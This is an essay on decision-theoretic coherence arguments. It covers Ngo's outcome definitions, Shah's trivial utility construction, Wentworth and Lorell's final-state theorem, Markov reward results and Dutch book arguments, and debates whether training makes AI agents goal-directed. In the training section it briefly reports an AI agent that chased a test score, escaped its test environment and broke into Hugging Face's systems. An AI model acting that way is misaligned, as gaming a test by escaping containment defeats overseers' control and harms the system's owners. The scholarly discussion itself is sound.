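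### Good news and good decisions

Jeffrey described the desirability of an act as its "news value", which is how much you would welcome the news that you were going to do it. This can differ from how much good the act would do. Broome gives the example of a prisoners' dilemma that you play against your twin. If you both act nice, you get 5 each, and if you both act nasty, you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You care only about your own payoff. Suppose you and your twin think so alike that, whichever you do, there is a 90% chance that she does the same. Then

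Des(you act nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5,

Des(you act nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

But your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. Most people conclude that you should act nasty, even though you would be pleased to learn that you were going to act nice.

Broome responds by treating Jeffrey's theory as an account of how good things are, not of what to do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly separates the way we represent an agent's beliefs and desires from the rule the agent uses to choose. One can use Jeffrey's representation and still choose acts for their effects. For a long time, though, Bolker's theorem supported choosing by news value, while causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects, had no adequate theorem. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) called this lack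 the causal theory's main foundational shortcoming and set out to remedy it.

An onlooker also can't assume that people choose the acts they would most welcome hearing about. Someone who acts nasty towards their twin may still rank "I act nice" higher in Jeffrey's sense.

### One prize after another

Ngo's argument that nobody can observe an agent's VNM preferences assumed that outcomes are exclusive. Jeffrey's theory allows outcomes to overlap, but Ngo wrote in a footnote that exclusivity only makes the argument shorter. Even if an agent can receive several outcomes, receiving one may change its preferences about the others. For example, someone who has just won $1 million will probably care less about winning other sums of money.

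The footnote is about successive outcomes rather than overlapping ones. "Prize" and "rain" overlap because both can be true of the same afternoon, and you can evaluate every combination of them before the fair begins. With successive outcomes, the agent receives one, learns something from it and may then choose again. Selden likewise restricts his analysis of bundles to a single occasion and leaves out consumers who find out what they have in one period before choosing for the next.

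Bolker's axioms, like the VNM axioms, apply only at a single moment, so Ngo is right that preferences may change after a win. However, his example doesn't require a change in what the agent wants. Suppose that having an extra $1 million is worth 10 to you and having an extra $2 million is worth 12. Winning a million on Monday then adds 10, and winning another on Wednesday adds only 2. You might go to great trouble to get a ticket for Monday's draw and, after winning, skip Wednesday's, even though your ranking of the possible totals hasn't changed. In Jeffrey's theory, Monday's result changes the value of winning on Wednesday much as news of rain would lower the value of the raffle prize from 8 to 6.

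Someone who wins on Monday and then decides that wealth is corrupting has changed more deeply. They ranked $2 million above $1 million on Monday and below it on Wednesday. Like you, they skip Wednesday's draw, so an onlooker who sees only which tickets people get can't tell the two of you apart.

Ngo's argument therefore still holds when outcomes overlap. Even in your case, whether your preferences changed depends on how finely we describe the prize. If we describe Wednesday's prize as "a million dollars", you wanted it on Monday and no longer do, but if we describe it as "a second million", you never wanted it very much.

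## What counts as an outcome: states, histories and descriptions

How finely we describe a prize such as "a million dollars" matters much more when we can only observe someone's behaviour than when we can ask what they meant, because a fine enough description can make any behaviour look coherent. Ngo ran into this difficulty in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* when he tried to apply the VNM idea of an outcome to a Markov decision process.

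### Two definitions

Ngo's first attempt, the state definition, treats each state of the process as an outcome. In our world, a state is a snapshot of the whole universe at one instant. A new outcome occurs at every time step, and a coherent agent ranks the possible outcomes regardless of what has already happened. His other attempt, the trajectory definition, treats a whole trajectory, from the first state to the last, as a single outcome. Only one outcome ever occurs, and the agent's preferences about the future can depend on the past in any way.

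Ngo tested both definitions on a traveller who pays $50 for each of three trips, from San Francisco to San Jose, from there to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. Suppose the traveller sets out with $150. On the state definition, they seem to prefer San Jose with $100 to San Francisco with $150, Berkeley with $50 to San Jose with $100, and San Francisco with nothing to Berkeley with $50. By transitivity, they prefer San Francisco with nothing to San Francisco with $150. Someone who wanted to get rid of their money could have this ranking, so the example works only if the traveller would rather keep the fare. Ngo addresses this by treating the money as a stand-in for anything the agent values.

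Under the trajectory definition, the traveller has made a single choice, to go round the loop and end up with nothing instead of staying in San Francisco with $150. People who enjoy a day out often make choices like this. Since Yudkowsky uses the round trip as an example of incoherence, Ngo infers that he wasn't thinking of preferences over trajectories.

If outcomes are states, an agent can't decide what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone when one state leads to another. On the taxi loop, someone in Berkeley who dislikes San Francisco may still ride there because the only way to San Jose is through it, so the ride doesn't show that they prefer San Francisco to Berkeley. To infer preferences from moves, we need a rule for combining the states along the way. Researchers have mostly either counted only the last state or added up a score for every step.

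### Shah's construction

The trajectory definition has a worse problem. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, published in 2018, Shah supposes that we know an agent's whole policy, and so know what it would do after every possible history. He then defines a utility for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

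Every policy maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each step that follows the policy and 0 for each step that departs from it. If the passenger's policy is to ride from every city, then over three steps, riding each time earns 3 and staying put once earns 2. If the policy is to stay put everywhere, staying each time earns 3 and riding once earns 2.

Shah lists three agents that count as utility maximisers on this reading: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit these agents, and it is hard to see what exploiting them would mean, since they don't seem to want anything. The robot might even contain a part that predicts the future accurately, as long as the predictions don't affect the twitching. One critic named this kind of utility function after the Texas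 sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

The recipe needs a repair when an agent's actions affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the passenger's policy is to catch a bus home, which ends the process. Catching it earns 1. Missing it earns 0 for that step, but the passenger may then have ten more steps in which to do whatever the policy prescribes for someone who has missed the bus, and so earn 10. The utility function would favour missing the bus. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out the remedy, which is to pay nothing at any later step once the agent has departed from the policy. Shah replied that he had been assuming a process without an end, for which either version works. (Later steps must then count for less and less, or the totals will be infinite.)

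This doesn't make the VNM theorem vacuous, because a policy contains far fewer preferences than the theorem requires, even when it covers every history. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais puzzle, a utility function over trajectories can give the highest value to the one in which the agent pays both pennies to move the switch. To show that someone's preferences over trajectories violate independence, we would have to offer them lotteries whose prizes are complete trajectories, such as a choice between one whole life for certain and a coin toss between two others. Shah accepted in a later discussion that expected-utility maximisation has content if we know what an agent would do in such cases. But we observe only one trajectory, and some ranking always puts it first. Ngo regards this as a decisive objection to using the trajectory definition for claims about how agents appear.

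### Trouble with snapshots

That leaves the state definition, which rules out some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that will have at least one reader in every year of the coming millennium. No snapshot of the world would show whether you had succeeded, because the records for some years may be missing or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song, and who won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they have played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about duties or virtues also have preferences over trajectories, and that almost everyone is like this to some extent.

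In principle, the laws of physics may be reversible, in which case a complete snapshot of the universe would contain enough information to work out who had read the book. Ngo doesn't want predictions about AI to depend on such low-level physics. He also notes that if the objection worked, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories. A more practical version of the same remedy is to add a record to the state, such as "someone has read the book every year so far". One extra record is enough to handle the author's case, but if we can add as many as we like, each state will contain its whole history, and Shah's construction will work for states too.

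A coherent agent can also choose either of two equally good outcomes, so if it finds *all* states equally good, every sequence of actions is coherent. Ngo considers ruling out preferences with too much indifference, but that requires deciding how much is too much. A commenter replied that if one drew rewards at random from a continuous range, ties for the best trajectory would almost never occur, which makes excluding ties less arbitrary. But real agents don't draw their preferences at random, and sensible ones are indifferent between many outcomes. As Ngo says, you probably don't care about the exact pattern of static on a television.

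The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state. They are slightly older, they remember the journey, and they may have sunburn. Their later choices are therefore between different states from their earlier ones, so no series of choices can reveal a cycle. We normally ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences, though the second offer is of an ice cream together with the memory of having refused one. But the axioms allow an agent to care a great deal about that memory. We can't declare memories irrelevant either, because someone who has been to San Francisco and back may have learned something there that is worth the fare.

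After dealing with these cases, Ngo was left with the prediction that advanced agents would appear coherent with respect to the features of the world that humans consider important, except those that extend over time. The prediction also required the agents to have reasonable starting beliefs and not to be indifferent too often. It could be true, but the theorems don't support it, because "important", "reasonable" and "too often" aren't mathematical terms.

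### When only the end matters

John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about a setting where the state definition does have content. The theorem doesn't depend on a trader running a money pump. The process is deterministic, so the current state and action determine the next state, and it stops at a fixed time T. The agent's policy may depend only on the time and the current state, and the agent cares only about the state at time T. An agent that finds all final states equally good is a trivial case, since every policy is optimal for it.

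A policy is inconsistent about final states X and Y if it leads to X from one position and to Y from another, though both states were reachable from each position. Such a policy can be optimal only if the agent finds X and Y equally good. If it is also inconsistent about Y and Z, all three must be equally good, and so on. According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal only in the trivial case, where all final states are equally good, are exactly those whose inconsistent choices connect all the final states in this way.

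Suppose taxis are free between any two of Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose, one time step remains, and a passenger stays put wherever they are. They could go from Berkeley to San Francisco but don't, so Berkeley must be at least as good to them. They also don't go from San Francisco to Berkeley, so the two must be equally good. The same reasoning applies to San Jose, so staying put everywhere is optimal only for someone who doesn't care where they end up. By contrast, going to San Jose from everywhere is optimal for anyone who likes San Jose best. Staying in Berkeley or San Francisco but leaving San Jose for San Francisco is optimal for someone who likes Berkeley and San Francisco equally and San Jose less.

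When several steps remain, we work backwards from the end. The value of a state S at time t is the best value within reach at the next step:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1),

where S′ ranges over the states that the agent can reach from S in one step. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest value. The argument about the final step then applies to earlier ones too. It also works for agents that are only nearly optimal. If each choice comes within some small amount ε of the best, an inconsistent choice between X and Y shows that their values differ by at most ε.

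Staying at home counts against a passenger because the taxis are free. Suppose instead that each ride costs $50 and the final state includes the passenger's money. Then staying at home is optimal for someone who only wants to be as rich as possible, and riding at every opportunity is optimal for someone who wants to be poor. The theorem still applies to this longer list of states, but it no longer rules out either policy.

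*Coherence of Caches and Agents* uses the same equation to test an agent's stored estimates. A cache is a store of answers that a program has already worked out. In a cache of Fibonacci numbers, each entry should be the sum of the previous two, so if you see 3, 5 and 11 in a row, you know that something has gone wrong without checking the rest. The agent in the main example has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn it can:

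- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

Only the final number earns points. From 23, these moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value of having 23 at time 5 should equal the largest of the values of having 23, 25, 22 or 70 at time 6. This is true however many points each final number earns, so someone who can read the agent's stored values can find an inconsistency without knowing the agent's goal.

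*Coherence of Caches and Agents* concludes that a system with inconsistent values doesn't maximise any utility function over final states. This is slightly too strong. If we add 10 to every value stored for time 5, those values no longer match the ones for time 6, but the agent only compares values for the same time, so its choices stay the same.

If we can see only a system's choices, we have to assume something about how it breaks ties. Suppose a system always swaps the food it starts with: a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. If we assume that an agent chooses at random when its best options are equally good, each swap must be a strict improvement, because the system always makes it. No values can make all three swaps improvements. If we assume only that an agent never chooses a worse option over a better one, all three foods must be equally good, but the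 system may still have preferences about other things. Assuming random tie-breaking closes Ngo's loophole, because indifference would then show up as random choice. However, under that assumption, a shopper who always takes the nearest of several identical tins also counts as incoherent.

### How much the theorem leaves out

The assumption that only the end matters is essential. If the agent can also receive rewards along the way, we can make any values consistent by setting the reward for moving from state x at time t to state y at time t + 1 to

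V(x, t) − V(y, t + 1).

Every move is then equally good, and we can make any policy optimal by reducing the reward for all the moves it doesn't make. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. You can produce any field with the right arrangement of charges, but away from the charges a field has to obey stricter equations. Similarly, their theorem rules out some policies when an agent is working towards something far in the future. Many goals are mixed. A commenter gave the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour at every step. We can't use the theorem to work out which policies make sense for Bob.

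It also depends on there being more than one way to reach the same state. Another commenter considered a process in which only one path connects any two states, like the branches of a tree. Every policy then counts as coherent. If each final state has a value of minus the number of times an agent must depart from the policy to get there, the policy always leads to the best final state still within reach. Language models are usually described as agents in a process of this kind, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action. A given text can arise in only one order, so every language model counts as coherent.

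Shah's construction works again in the tree, because each state contains its own history. The real world is also a tree if we describe it in enough detail, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. To apply the theorem to the passenger, we first have to decide to count Berkeley before the trip and Berkeley after it as the same state.

Wentworth and Lorell also state that the theorem does not cover uncertainty. Their proof fails if the agent can't see which state it is in.

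### Adding up rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent's preferences usually depend on more than the final state, but not on the history in arbitrary ways. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, often discounting later ones, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward Markov. Which preferences over histories can a Markov reward express?

In 2021 David Abel and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning, considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. They proved that for each of these there are tasks that no Markov reward can capture. They also gave efficient methods for finding a suitable reward in a given environment if one exists.

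Suppose a singer has two verses to sing, each in C or D, and wants to sing both in the same key, but doesn't mind which. If the state records only which verse the singer has reached, no rewards can fit these preferences. The singer prefers C followed by C to C followed by D, so the reward for singing the second verse in C must be higher than the reward for singing it in D. But the singer also prefers D followed by D to D followed by C, so it must also be lower. Adding the key of the first verse to the state solves this, because the second reward can then depend on whether the keys match.

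The timeless book example has the same problem. Suppose the book has to last only two years, and being read in only one of them is no better than never being read. Then readers in either year alone must add nothing to the total reward. So a Markov reward gives two years of readers no more than none, unless the state records whether the book was read in the first year.

Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh approached the question in 2022 by adding conditions to the VNM axioms. Suppose an agent has VNM-coherent preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, and taking a step t doesn't change how it ranks what could come next. Since VNM utilities are unique except for their zero and unit, the utility of t followed by a history h must be

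u(t then h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where m(t) is positive. The step contributes a reward and multiplies the importance of everything after it. This is more general than an ordinary discounted total, because the multiplier can be greater than 1 and can vary from step to step. The singer violates the condition, because singing the first verse in C makes C the better key for the second. With further conditions, one gets an ordinary sum of rewards, and then an agent whose utility is the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state. An agent of that last kind cares only about where it ends up, like those in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.

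Later that year Michael Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what an agent's preferences must be like for a discounted Markov reward to represent them. They added one condition to the VNM axioms, which is easiest to understand without discounting. Let A and B be two possible futures, and toss a fair coin. In one arrangement, heads gives you t followed by A and tails gives you B. In the other, heads gives you t followed by B and tails gives you A. You must be indifferent between the arrangements. In terms of utility, this means that

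u(t then A) − u(A) = u(t then B) − u(B).

The step t therefore adds the same amount of utility whatever comes after it, and that amount is its reward, r(t). With a discount γ, the odds of heads to tails change from 1:1 to 1:γ, and the utility of t followed by A becomes r(t) + γu(A).

The singer wouldn't be indifferent between the two arrangements. Let t be a first verse in C, A a verse in C, and B a verse in D. The first arrangement gives either two matching verses or a single verse in D. The second gives either two clashing verses or a single verse in C. Anyone who wants the keys to match will prefer the first.

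A definition of coherence based on Markov rewards would therefore have some content, unlike the trajectory definition, but it would count a sensible singer as incoherent unless the state included the right facts about the past. The theorems take the list of states as given. Sometimes even a complete record of the past isn't enough. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate drew attention to goals that concern what *could* happen, such as always being able to return to where you started. Whether a journey satisfies this goal depends on whether there is a road back, even if you never try to use it.

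### Maurice's holiday

Broome has a well-known example of someone who cares about what he could have done. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly.

These preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice has an answer. Staying at home after turning down Rome is harmless, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and he regards these as two different outcomes. There are then four outcomes, which he ranks like this, from best to worst:

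1. staying at home after turning down Rome;
2. visiting Rome;
3. going mountaineering;
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains.

This ranking is transitive, but anyone can give the same answer. If every outcome includes the option that the agent turned down, no pattern of choices between pairs can form a cycle. The philosopher James Dreier calls this fine individuation and argues that it "threatens to trivialize the axioms". Shah's construction raises the same problem for expected utility. Dreier also doubts that the alternatives on two occasions could be exactly the same, which is Ngo's point about the traveller who comes home with sunburn.

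Transitivity still requires Maurice to prefer staying at home after turning down Rome to staying at home after turning down the mountains. But nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because he can't decide after the fact what he turned down. Broome distinguishes preferences like this from practical ones, which concern options a person could choose between. An onlooker who sees only Maurice's choices therefore can't tell whether he has the preference that would make him coherent. Dreier's remedy, as Shah summarises it, is to ask people whether they were drawing these fine distinctions, and to count them as inconsistent if they weren't.

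Broome proposed a more demanding remedy, on which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. If cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to mind staying at home, he has four outcomes and no cycle, but if it isn't, he has three outcomes and his preferences are intransitive. This rule lets the author distinguish a book read every year from one forgotten for a century, but it doesn't let anyone excuse a cycle by citing the pattern of static on a television.

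These requirements give the axioms content again, but they also limit what we can rationally want. Many people who like decision theory follow David Hume in thinking that rationality governs only how our wants fit together. Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable, because the axioms hardly restrict practical preferences unless we add requirements of indifference. That is a problem for philosophers who want coherence to be purely formal. Someone trying to predict a machine has a different problem, because the machine may care about something that no rational person would. Broome's principle would let us call the machine irrational but wouldn't help us predict what it will do.

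### Distinctions that an optimiser would notice

In the discussion of Ngo's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested a way to group trajectories into outcomes that doesn't depend on what is rational. Since Yudkowsky's argument relies on optimisation to remove losses, Dai counts two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them.

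For a robot that twitches in a random sequence, Shah's construction needs a utility function that favours exactly the trajectories containing that sequence. But no likely optimisation process distinguishes between such sequences, so any group that contains one of these trajectories also contains others with different twitches. A utility function over the groups therefore cannot single out what the robot does.

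This blocks the construction, but it excludes less behaviour than one might hope. The robot still counts as coherent if it is indifferent between the groups it can reach. The traveller who goes round the loop can count as coherent even while strictly preferring to do so. A programmer would certainly distinguish "went round and lost $150" from "stayed and kept the money", so these are different outcomes, and a utility function may rank either one first. Dai's proposal limits which distinctions an agent can draw, but the agent can still prefer either side of those it draws. The groups may also not always be well defined. If no process would notice a delay of one second, a series of unnoticeable steps leads from a prompt arrival to one a week late.

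Dai wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument would support. Ngo replied that coherence arguments don't help very much if we rely on empirical facts about which goals to expect. Grace (2021) gives them a larger but indirect role. She says the arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". If they have an effect, it will be because incoherence gives the agent a reason to reform its own preferences, or leads its designers or a selection process to change them.

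### Whether training removes strange preferences

Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2026 comment under Shah's post, where he said that Shah's objection missed how the argument works. Suppose an AI would pay a penny to swap bananas for apples, cherries for bananas, and apples for cherries. Almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will score strategies that trade in circles lower, and natural selection works against such strategies in organisms too. This is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An AI *could* have an overwhelming preference for histories with circular trades, but he argued that reinforcement learning would "crush out" such preferences. As evidence that real systems don't end up with them, he cited "Huggingface", presumably referring to an incident that July. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face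 hack*, an AI agent pursuing a test score escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In its strongest form, this reply supplies what Dai's proposal lacks. The training process distinguishes the round trip from staying at home and favours staying at home, so nobody has to decide whether the traveller's tastes are rational. An agent that spends resources on round trips gets worse results than one that doesn't, and training changes it until it stops making them.

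Another commenter answered that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will act like an effective utility maximiser. Shah's point was that the first part needs its own argument. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had now given a perfectly good one, especially since developers already train AI systems with rewards for verifiably correct results. He expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem supports this prediction about what developers will do, and he thought the gap left important room for AI safety work. He also complained that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume the first part without saying so.

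Shah had granted much of this years before. In his original post he agreed that nobody would build a twitching robot, but said that this is a fact about people and not a consequence of the theorems. In a later comment he said he had come to think it more likely that reinforcement learning would lead to powerful AI, and therefore more likely that such an AI would have goals.

A third commenter objected that "coherence arguments" has always covered a wide range of arguments, including the one about training. That objection is about words, but an example from the same discussion is more useful. In it, a class of teenagers runs a pretend stock market. They want the share prices to match their favourite funny numbers and don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money, so nobody takes the huge and obvious opportunities for profit. The third commenter replied that these students would soon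 run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded coherently. The answer was that this assumes somebody in the room wants the money, and whether AIs will be like that is what's in dispute.

Training can serve the same purpose as the student who wants the money, but only for behaviour that affects the grade. An agent that reaches the right result by the shortest route, and twitches along the way without affecting its performance, will get full marks, so training gives it no reason to stop twitching. Developers can also grade the route. If they mark an agent down for reaching the right answer by cheating, and the training works, the agent will learn to care about histories.

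## Acting on partial information over time

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to an agent that can see which state it is in. Most agents get only a signal about the state, such as a weather forecast, so a sensible choice can turn out badly. We wouldn't call someone incoherent for getting wet after a forecast of sunshine. We can instead judge their policy, which specifies what they do for each signal they might receive.

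Suppose it will either rain tomorrow or stay dry. You score 1 if you carry an umbrella in the rain or leave it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the weather is going to be, the forecast has an 80% chance of being right. Without randomising, you have four possible policies, with these expected scores:

| Policy | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 |
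| Always carry the umbrella | 1 | 0 |
| Never carry it | 0 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite. No policy dominates always carrying the umbrella, because that does best in the rain, or never carrying it, because that does best in dry weather.

Let p be your credence in rain before you hear the forecast. Following the forecast has an expected score of 0.8, always carrying the umbrella has p, and never carrying it has 1 − p. So following the forecast is best if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, always carrying the umbrella is best if p is higher, and never carrying it is best if p is lower. Doing the opposite of what the forecast recommends has an expected score of 0.2, so it isn't best for any p.

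Someone who acts against a forecast may still have taken it into account. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.9 and you hear a dry forecast from a source that is right 80% of the time, rain or dry. Bayes' rule lowers your credence to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so you should still carry the umbrella. Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2015) proves the general result that you can find the best policy for given starting credences by taking each possible signal separately, updating on it by Bayes' rule, and choosing the action with the highest expected payoff.

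### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald studied policies like these in statistics, where the signals are data and the actions are estimates or decisions. The finite version of his theorem assumes finitely many states, signals and actions. It takes the payoffs and the probability of each signal in each state as given, and lets the agent randomise. A policy is then undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. (A prior is a set of credences held before the signal arrives.)

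The easy direction to prove is that a policy can't be dominated if it is optimal under a prior that gives every state some weight. A policy that dominated it would do at least as well in every state and better in at least one, so it would do better on average under that prior.

To prove the other direction, we plot each policy as a point, with its score in the rain on one axis and its score in dry weather on the other. By randomising between policies, we can reach any point in the four-sided figure whose corners are the four policies. The undominated points lie on the edge that runs from (1, 0) through (0.8, 0.8) to (0, 1). Because the figure is convex, we can draw a straight line through any of these points with the whole figure on one side of it. The slope of the line gives the prior. For example, the line through "always carry" and "follow" corresponds to a credence in rain of 0.8, at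 which the two policies are equally good.

The prior has to give every state positive probability because an agent certain of one state doesn't care how its policy does in the others. Suppose a forecast never misses rain but recognises only 60% of dry days. Following it scores 1 in the rain and 0.6 in dry weather, while always carrying the umbrella scores 1 and 0. Someone certain of rain finds both policies optimal, even though following the forecast dominates. *On Experiments* (2025) omits this condition, so its theorem is correct only if a policy counts as dominated when another does better in *every* state.

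With infinitely many actions, requiring a positive prior can exclude some that are undominated. Suppose a forecaster can announce any probability of rain and the penalty is the square of the error. Announcing 100% is undominated because no other announcement does as well if it rains, but it is optimal only under a prior that gives zero probability to dry weather. General versions of the theorem therefore have a weaker conclusion. Wald's *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) concludes that for every policy, there is a policy that is optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every state. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) proves this for infinitely many states when, among other conditions, each policy's expected loss varies continuously with the state.

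Defining coherence as being undominated rules out doing the opposite of the forecast, which leaves a person worse off than they need to be, but it allows the other three policies. Following the forecast is compatible with any prior from 0.2 to 0.8, so choosing an undominated policy doesn't always identify a single prior, although *On Experiments* describes the two choices as equivalent. The definition also takes the payoffs and signal probabilities as given, and someone who thinks the forecast is wrong 80% of the time has a good reason to do the opposite.

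People don't always abandon a policy they know is dominated. Rougier points out that they may not know which policy dominates it, and that switching to an arbitrary undominated policy may make things worse. For example, someone who does the opposite of what the forecast suggests would lose by switching to "always carry" if the weather stayed dry. Rougier's main example is maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimating unknown quantities from data. Charles Stein found an estimator that dominates it when one estimates several averages together and measures error by its square, but applied statisticians still mostly use maximum likelihood. This is some evidence against expecting optimisation to remove every dominated policy quickly, though the loss is often small.

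### Betting before and after the news

Choosing a whole policy in advance isn't always practical, and many agents wait for new information and then act on what they believe at that point. David Lewis and Paul Teller showed that an agent can lose money for certain if it changes its credences by a rule other than conditionalisation. Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited it to Lewis.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with numbers, to which we can add a story. You think there is a 1/5 chance of a storm tonight, a 1/5 chance that the bridge will close, and a 1/10 chance of both. Your credence that the bridge will close given a storm is therefore 1/2. But if you learn that there is a storm, you will raise it to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this offers you three deals:

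- You pay 2 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if there is a storm.
- You receive 50 cents and owe $1 if the bridge closes, but the deal is off if there is no storm.
- If there is a storm, you pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge closes.

You consider each deal fair when the bookmaker offers it, and these are the results:

| | No storm | Storm, bridge closes | Storm, bridge stays open |
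|---|---|---|---|
| Storm ticket | −2¢ | +8¢ | +8¢ |
| Conditional deal | 0 | −50¢ | +50¢ |
| Later ticket | 0 | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Total | −2¢ | −2¢ | −2¢ |

In effect, you sell a ticket on the bridge for 50 cents and buy it back for 60 if there is a storm. The storm ticket spreads this loss so you lose 2 cents whatever happens. Conversely, an agent that starts out thinking every state possible and always conditionalises can't lose for certain in this way.

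The bookmaker has to know your rule before the news arrives. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that this trap doesn't work on someone who hears about the storm and then picks a new credence without following any rule. The argument is about plans, and *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the requirement in those terms. Suppose you have a list of things you might learn, exactly one of which will be true. For each one to which you give a positive credence, you should *plan* to adopt your present credences conditional on it. You might not carry out the plan, so the requirement constrains behaviour less than it first appears to.

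Some philosophers doubt the argument for conditionalisation because a similar one seems to support Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which is much less plausible. According to Reflection, your credence in a claim now should be 0.9 on the supposition that your credence in it tomorrow will be 0.9. This is bad advice for someone who expects to be drunk tomorrow night and certain that they can drive safely. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that violating Reflection doesn't lead to a sure loss. The bookmaker has to know what your credence is tomorrow, and if he gets it wrong, he may fail to make the last bet and you may end up ahead. In the storm example, by contrast, a bookmaker who knows your updating rule only has to find out whether there is a storm. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalisation succeeds.

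A bookmaker also can't guarantee a profit from someone who conditionalises but misjudges how reliable the signals are. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, therefore propose a stricter test, which looks for bets that lose on average in every state. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, but you think it is right 95% of the time, and you start with a credence of 0.5 in rain. After a forecast of rain, you will accept a bet that wins $1 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. After a forecast of dry weather, you will accept the reverse. You win whenever the forecast is right, so there is no sure loss. But whatever the weather, your average result is

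0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $10 = −$1.20.

Catonini and Lanzani prove that someone could construct such bets against anyone who misjudges the signals in a way that affects their conclusions. They also describe Larry, who wants to see fireworks that are in the square, at the marina or in the park, and takes the first bus that comes. If he finds nothing at the marina, he becomes convinced that the fireworks are in the square. If he finds nothing in the park, he becomes convinced that they are at the marina, and if he finds nothing in the square, that they are in the park. In each case he accepts a bet that wins 9 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, Larry is equally likely to end up at either wrong place. He wins 9 at one and loses 10 at the other, so he loses on average.

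Catonini and Lanzani suggest that a population of Larrys who spread out over the city and lost money as a group would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. Their test suits Yudkowsky's claim better than a test for sure losses does, because training and natural selection respond to average results. But their test uses the true signal probabilities, so it measures how accurate an agent is about its evidence as well as how well its beliefs fit together.

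### Sticking to a plan

Betting arguments concern beliefs, but the economist Peter Hammond used choices over time to argue for the independence axiom itself. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he represents a decision as a tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice, a chance event occurs or an uncertain state is revealed. He assumes that the agent's behaviour is defined for every such tree, and that at each point the agent behaves as it would if the tree started there. He also assumes that the consequences it selects depend only on which consequences are available, not on the shape of the tree. From these premises, Hammond derives a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. If the agent's behaviour is also continuous, the agent must maximise expected utility.

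Yudkowsky's version of the Allais puzzle illustrates this. In one decision tree, someone with the usual preferences has a 90% chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. If they treat that choice as if the tree started there, they take the million, which gives them a 10% chance of $1 million overall. A second tree offers the same overall results, but they have to choose before they know whether the initial 90% chance of nothing has come up. There they choose the 9% chance of $5 million. Their choice between the same overall results therefore depends on the shape of the tree, and Hammond rules out such dependence.

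The economist Mark Machina denied that agents should treat a later choice as if the decision tree started there. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. Her daughter wins the toss, but her son reminds her that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance. Similarly, people who have survived a 90% risk of getting nothing may reasonably let that risk affect what they want next.

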